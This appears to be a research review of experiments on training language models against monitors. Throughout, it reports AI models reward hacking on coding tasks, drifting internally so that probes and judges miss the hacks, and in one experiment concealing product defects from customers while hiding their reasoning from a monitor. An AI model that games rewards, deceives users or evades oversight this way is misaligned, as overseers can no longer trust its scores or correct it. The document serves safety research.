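A probe trained on examples of the particular hack should be harder to evade. Wong and colleagues trained one on answers from three of the unmonitored coding runs, and it classified 94% of test answers correctly. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, none ended in hacking or showed representation drift.

The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but this time the model's internal activity drifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32, at least as much as with the general-purpose probe. Changing the order of the training problems was apparently enough to start the evasion. Developers would rarely want to repeat an expensive training run exactly, so the perfect result on the old seeds has little practical use.

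Drift can also happen when the model isn't hacking. In one run, Wong and colleagues used an oversensitive probe that at first flagged about 60% of the model's answers, all of them false alarms because the model never hacked. By the end of training the probe flagged almost nothing, and the run looked like a complete success. But when they tested the probe on known hacks, the share it detected had fallen from 89% to 48%. The model had drifted to avoid false alarms, and if it had started hacking later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the hacks.

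### How strong should the penalty be?

A light penalty may not deter hacking even if the monitor never makes a mistake. If a flag subtracts 1.5 points instead of 3, a hack that the monitor always catches still earns 2 points, while an honest attempt with a 35% success rate averages 1.55. In the experiments with light or infrequent penalties, the model hacked without evading the monitor and incurred the penalty.

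Heavy penalties cause a different problem. In one setting, the penalty rose with the probe's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for correct code, so avoiding the probe could affect the model's score more than writing good code. In 40% of these runs, the model learned to give answers that didn't set off the probe but made no real attempt at the problem.

Developers can also drop flagged answers from training without penalising them. With probes, this prevented representation drift completely, perhaps because training no longer compares flagged answers with unflagged ones, so the model learns little about what the probe detects. The model could still learn the hacks that the probe missed. Even when Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to drop every hack, four runs in ten ended in hacking. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they didn't count as hacks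 and stayed in training, and no penalty discouraged the model from replacing the tests.

Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Before training, the model could solve 20% of the standard coding problems and 49% of an easier set. Only 60% of unmonitored runs on the easier set ended in hacking, and hacking began about 70 training steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking, not just delayed it. This is likely because training compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a hack is reinforced less when several honest answers also earn full marks.

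### Do the improvements carry over to other tasks?

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In some designs they also used a more capable judge, and in others they used a probe and dropped the answers it flagged instead of penalising them. The table shows how much each design reduced hacking compared with having no monitor.

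| Task | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | no reduction | 22 percentage points |
| Medical questions | Judge | some reduction | 23 points |
| Biographies | Probe | no reduction | 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | no reduction | 86 points |

On the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. However, the probe's threshold had to be so sensitive that it flagged 48% of the sample answers that weren't hacks. That false-positive rate is tolerable when a flag only removes an answer from training, but it would make the probe useless as an alarm for human reviewers.

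The biography judge ended the hacking as Wong and colleagues defined it, but the biographies were still less accurate than when the model trained without the loophole. A fact-checking program confirmed 32% of the claims with the judge, 49% without the loophole, and 11% with no monitor. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, although it had caught 68% of the examples in its own test.

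All of these results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. A larger model might find subtler hacks, and developers of real systems often don't know what to look for.

### When the monitor goes quiet

A low monitor score can mean either good behaviour or successful evasion, so developers need another way to tell the two apart. Zhou and Tao (2026) demonstrate this in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, using a model that was rewarded for passing one visible test of its code. They ran other tests, not used in training, to check whether the code worked.

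Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because a shortcut usually needs little working out. They trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed. By the end, the median suspicion score was zero in all six runs, but hacks made up 9% to 16% of the answers in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. In the runs with more hacking, the model had learned to commit to the shortcut later than the monitor could measure.

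A third monitor, a probe, gave scores close to zero because during training it read a different position in the text from the one where it had earlier distinguished hacks from honest answers fairly well. Its score at the new position was near zero from the start, so the model didn't need to evade it. Over 95% of the final answers in all three runs were hacks, but anyone watching only the score would have drawn the same reassuring conclusion. Six runs with the first two monitors are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that the score alone doesn't distinguish the outcomes.

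### Can training make the reasoning readable again?

Once a model's reasoning has stopped revealing what it does, developers may be able to repair it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. For each task x, the model writes several pieces of reasoning z, each followed by an answer o. The reward for one of these pairs is

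[log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z′))] / length of o,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and the average covers all the reasoning z′ sampled for that task. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is positive. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about which answer was coming.

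A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how much the model's answers can differ from the original model's answers when both are given the same reasoning.

They tested the method on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and to hide the cheating from a monitor of its reasoning. They also trained a version that earned reward only for the length of its reasoning, to check that the benefit didn't come just from reasoning longer.

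| | Before | After repair | Rewarded for length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Share of hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms among other answers | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Hacks that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%, mostly because the model switched to reasoning that led to correct code. Without the limit on how answers follow from reasoning, the monitor caught more of the hacks (54.5%), but false alarms rose to 20% and correct solutions fell to 21%.

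The method never uses the monitor's verdicts, so it gives the model no direct reward for evading that monitor. This makes it a promising alternative to penalties, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to test whether the improvement persists under more training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Should developers train on the monitor at all?

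Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internal activity "the most forbidden technique", and many object to training on its written reasoning for the same reason. Their main argument is that a monitor is more useful for testing a model than for training it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which 10 of every 100 models developers might train are aligned, meaning they behave as intended. Nine of those 10 pass an alignment test, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned models.

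If developers use the test only after training, and discard each model that fails, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalise failure during training, and the test is easy to get around, almost every model will pass. A model that passes has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without a test. MacDermott presents this as Goodhart's law applying to training on the test but not to discarding models that fail it.

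The example depends heavily on its numbers. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing the test raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Selection is also expensive. In the original example, only 18 models in 100 pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. And if every training method they know has the same flaw, trying another won't help.

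OpenAI's policy is to avoid scoring its models' reasoning in reinforcement learning. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), it disclosed that it had done so by mistake for some models. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor, but kept the policy because it expects that enough training pressure would make it so. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying those models. The incidents suggest that a limited amount of such training isn't necessarily disastrous, but they don't show that it is safe.

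Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, opposes a taboo on this research but is unsure whether using the methods on leading models would do more good than harm. All training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and a model's internal activity might reveal things that its answers don't, such as whether it behaved well only because it was being watched. In a reply quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen argues that developers need to keep some way of checking a model that they haven't trained on. If they train on its answers, they can still check its reasoning, and if they train on its reasoning, they can still check its internal activity, but if they train on its internal activity, they have nothing left to check. Nanda responds that internal activity can be read in many ways, and breaking one probe need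 not break the others.

Wong and colleagues' results support both sides of this exchange. When they trained against a probe on one layer of the model, probe scores fell on that layer and a nearby one but not on more distant layers, so a second probe elsewhere might still have worked. But training against a separate judge reduced its accuracy by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A monitor that developers hold back, like the hidden classifier in Predict-Detect, is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the one they train against.

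Monitors that check different information may also be harder to evade together. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to hide flaws in code. The model could use its reasoning to evade a single monitor more effectively, but when one monitor read the code and a second read both the code and the reasoning, it couldn't do this without being flagged by the second. The post favours training on some monitors and keeping others for checking. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly argues that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve.

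Training on a monitor therefore seems defensible where developers have a good independent check, such as hidden tests of code, and can discard a model that fails it. Without such a check, they couldn't tell success from evasion, and the case for leaving the monitor out of training is much stronger. This applies particularly to deception, where the monitor may be their only evidence. Updating the monitor during training, which is normal for a spam filter, could make the problem worse. Nanda worries that a model trained against a constantly retrained probe may end up with internal activity that no probe can read easily. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards.

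### How far does the comparison with human evaders hold?

The mathematics is very similar. A seller or applicant chooses the change that gains most after subtracting its cost. Reinforcement learning often maximises

reward − β × (distance from the original model),

so β acts like a manipulation cost. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising β pushed the rate of lying towards zero. This only works if the original model is fairly honest. It also gives developers a control that a marketplace lacks, since eBay can't decide how much effort it takes a seller to reword a listing.

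Developers have other advantages over the owner of a filter. They can examine every answer, choose easier problems, return to an earlier version of the model, or discard it. But a coding run in Wong and colleagues' study scored more than 100,000 answers, many more attempts than most human evaders could make. A probe also measures features inside the evader, and training can change those features without changing the answer's wording.

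The comparison is weakest on intention, because a model can learn to evade a monitor without knowing the monitor exists. Deliberate evasion may be harder for a model than for a person. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes it as reassuring that models have difficulty controlling their written reasoning. But training can change that reasoning even if the model can't change it deliberately.

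Some models do react to what they have learned about a monitor. Anwar and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a model trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found signs of concealment. The model's reasoning became harder to read, even though none of the documents contained examples of disguised reasoning and the model was never penalised for what it wrote. This is closer to the behaviour of the Chinese video creators, who changed their captions because of what they had heard about a filter.
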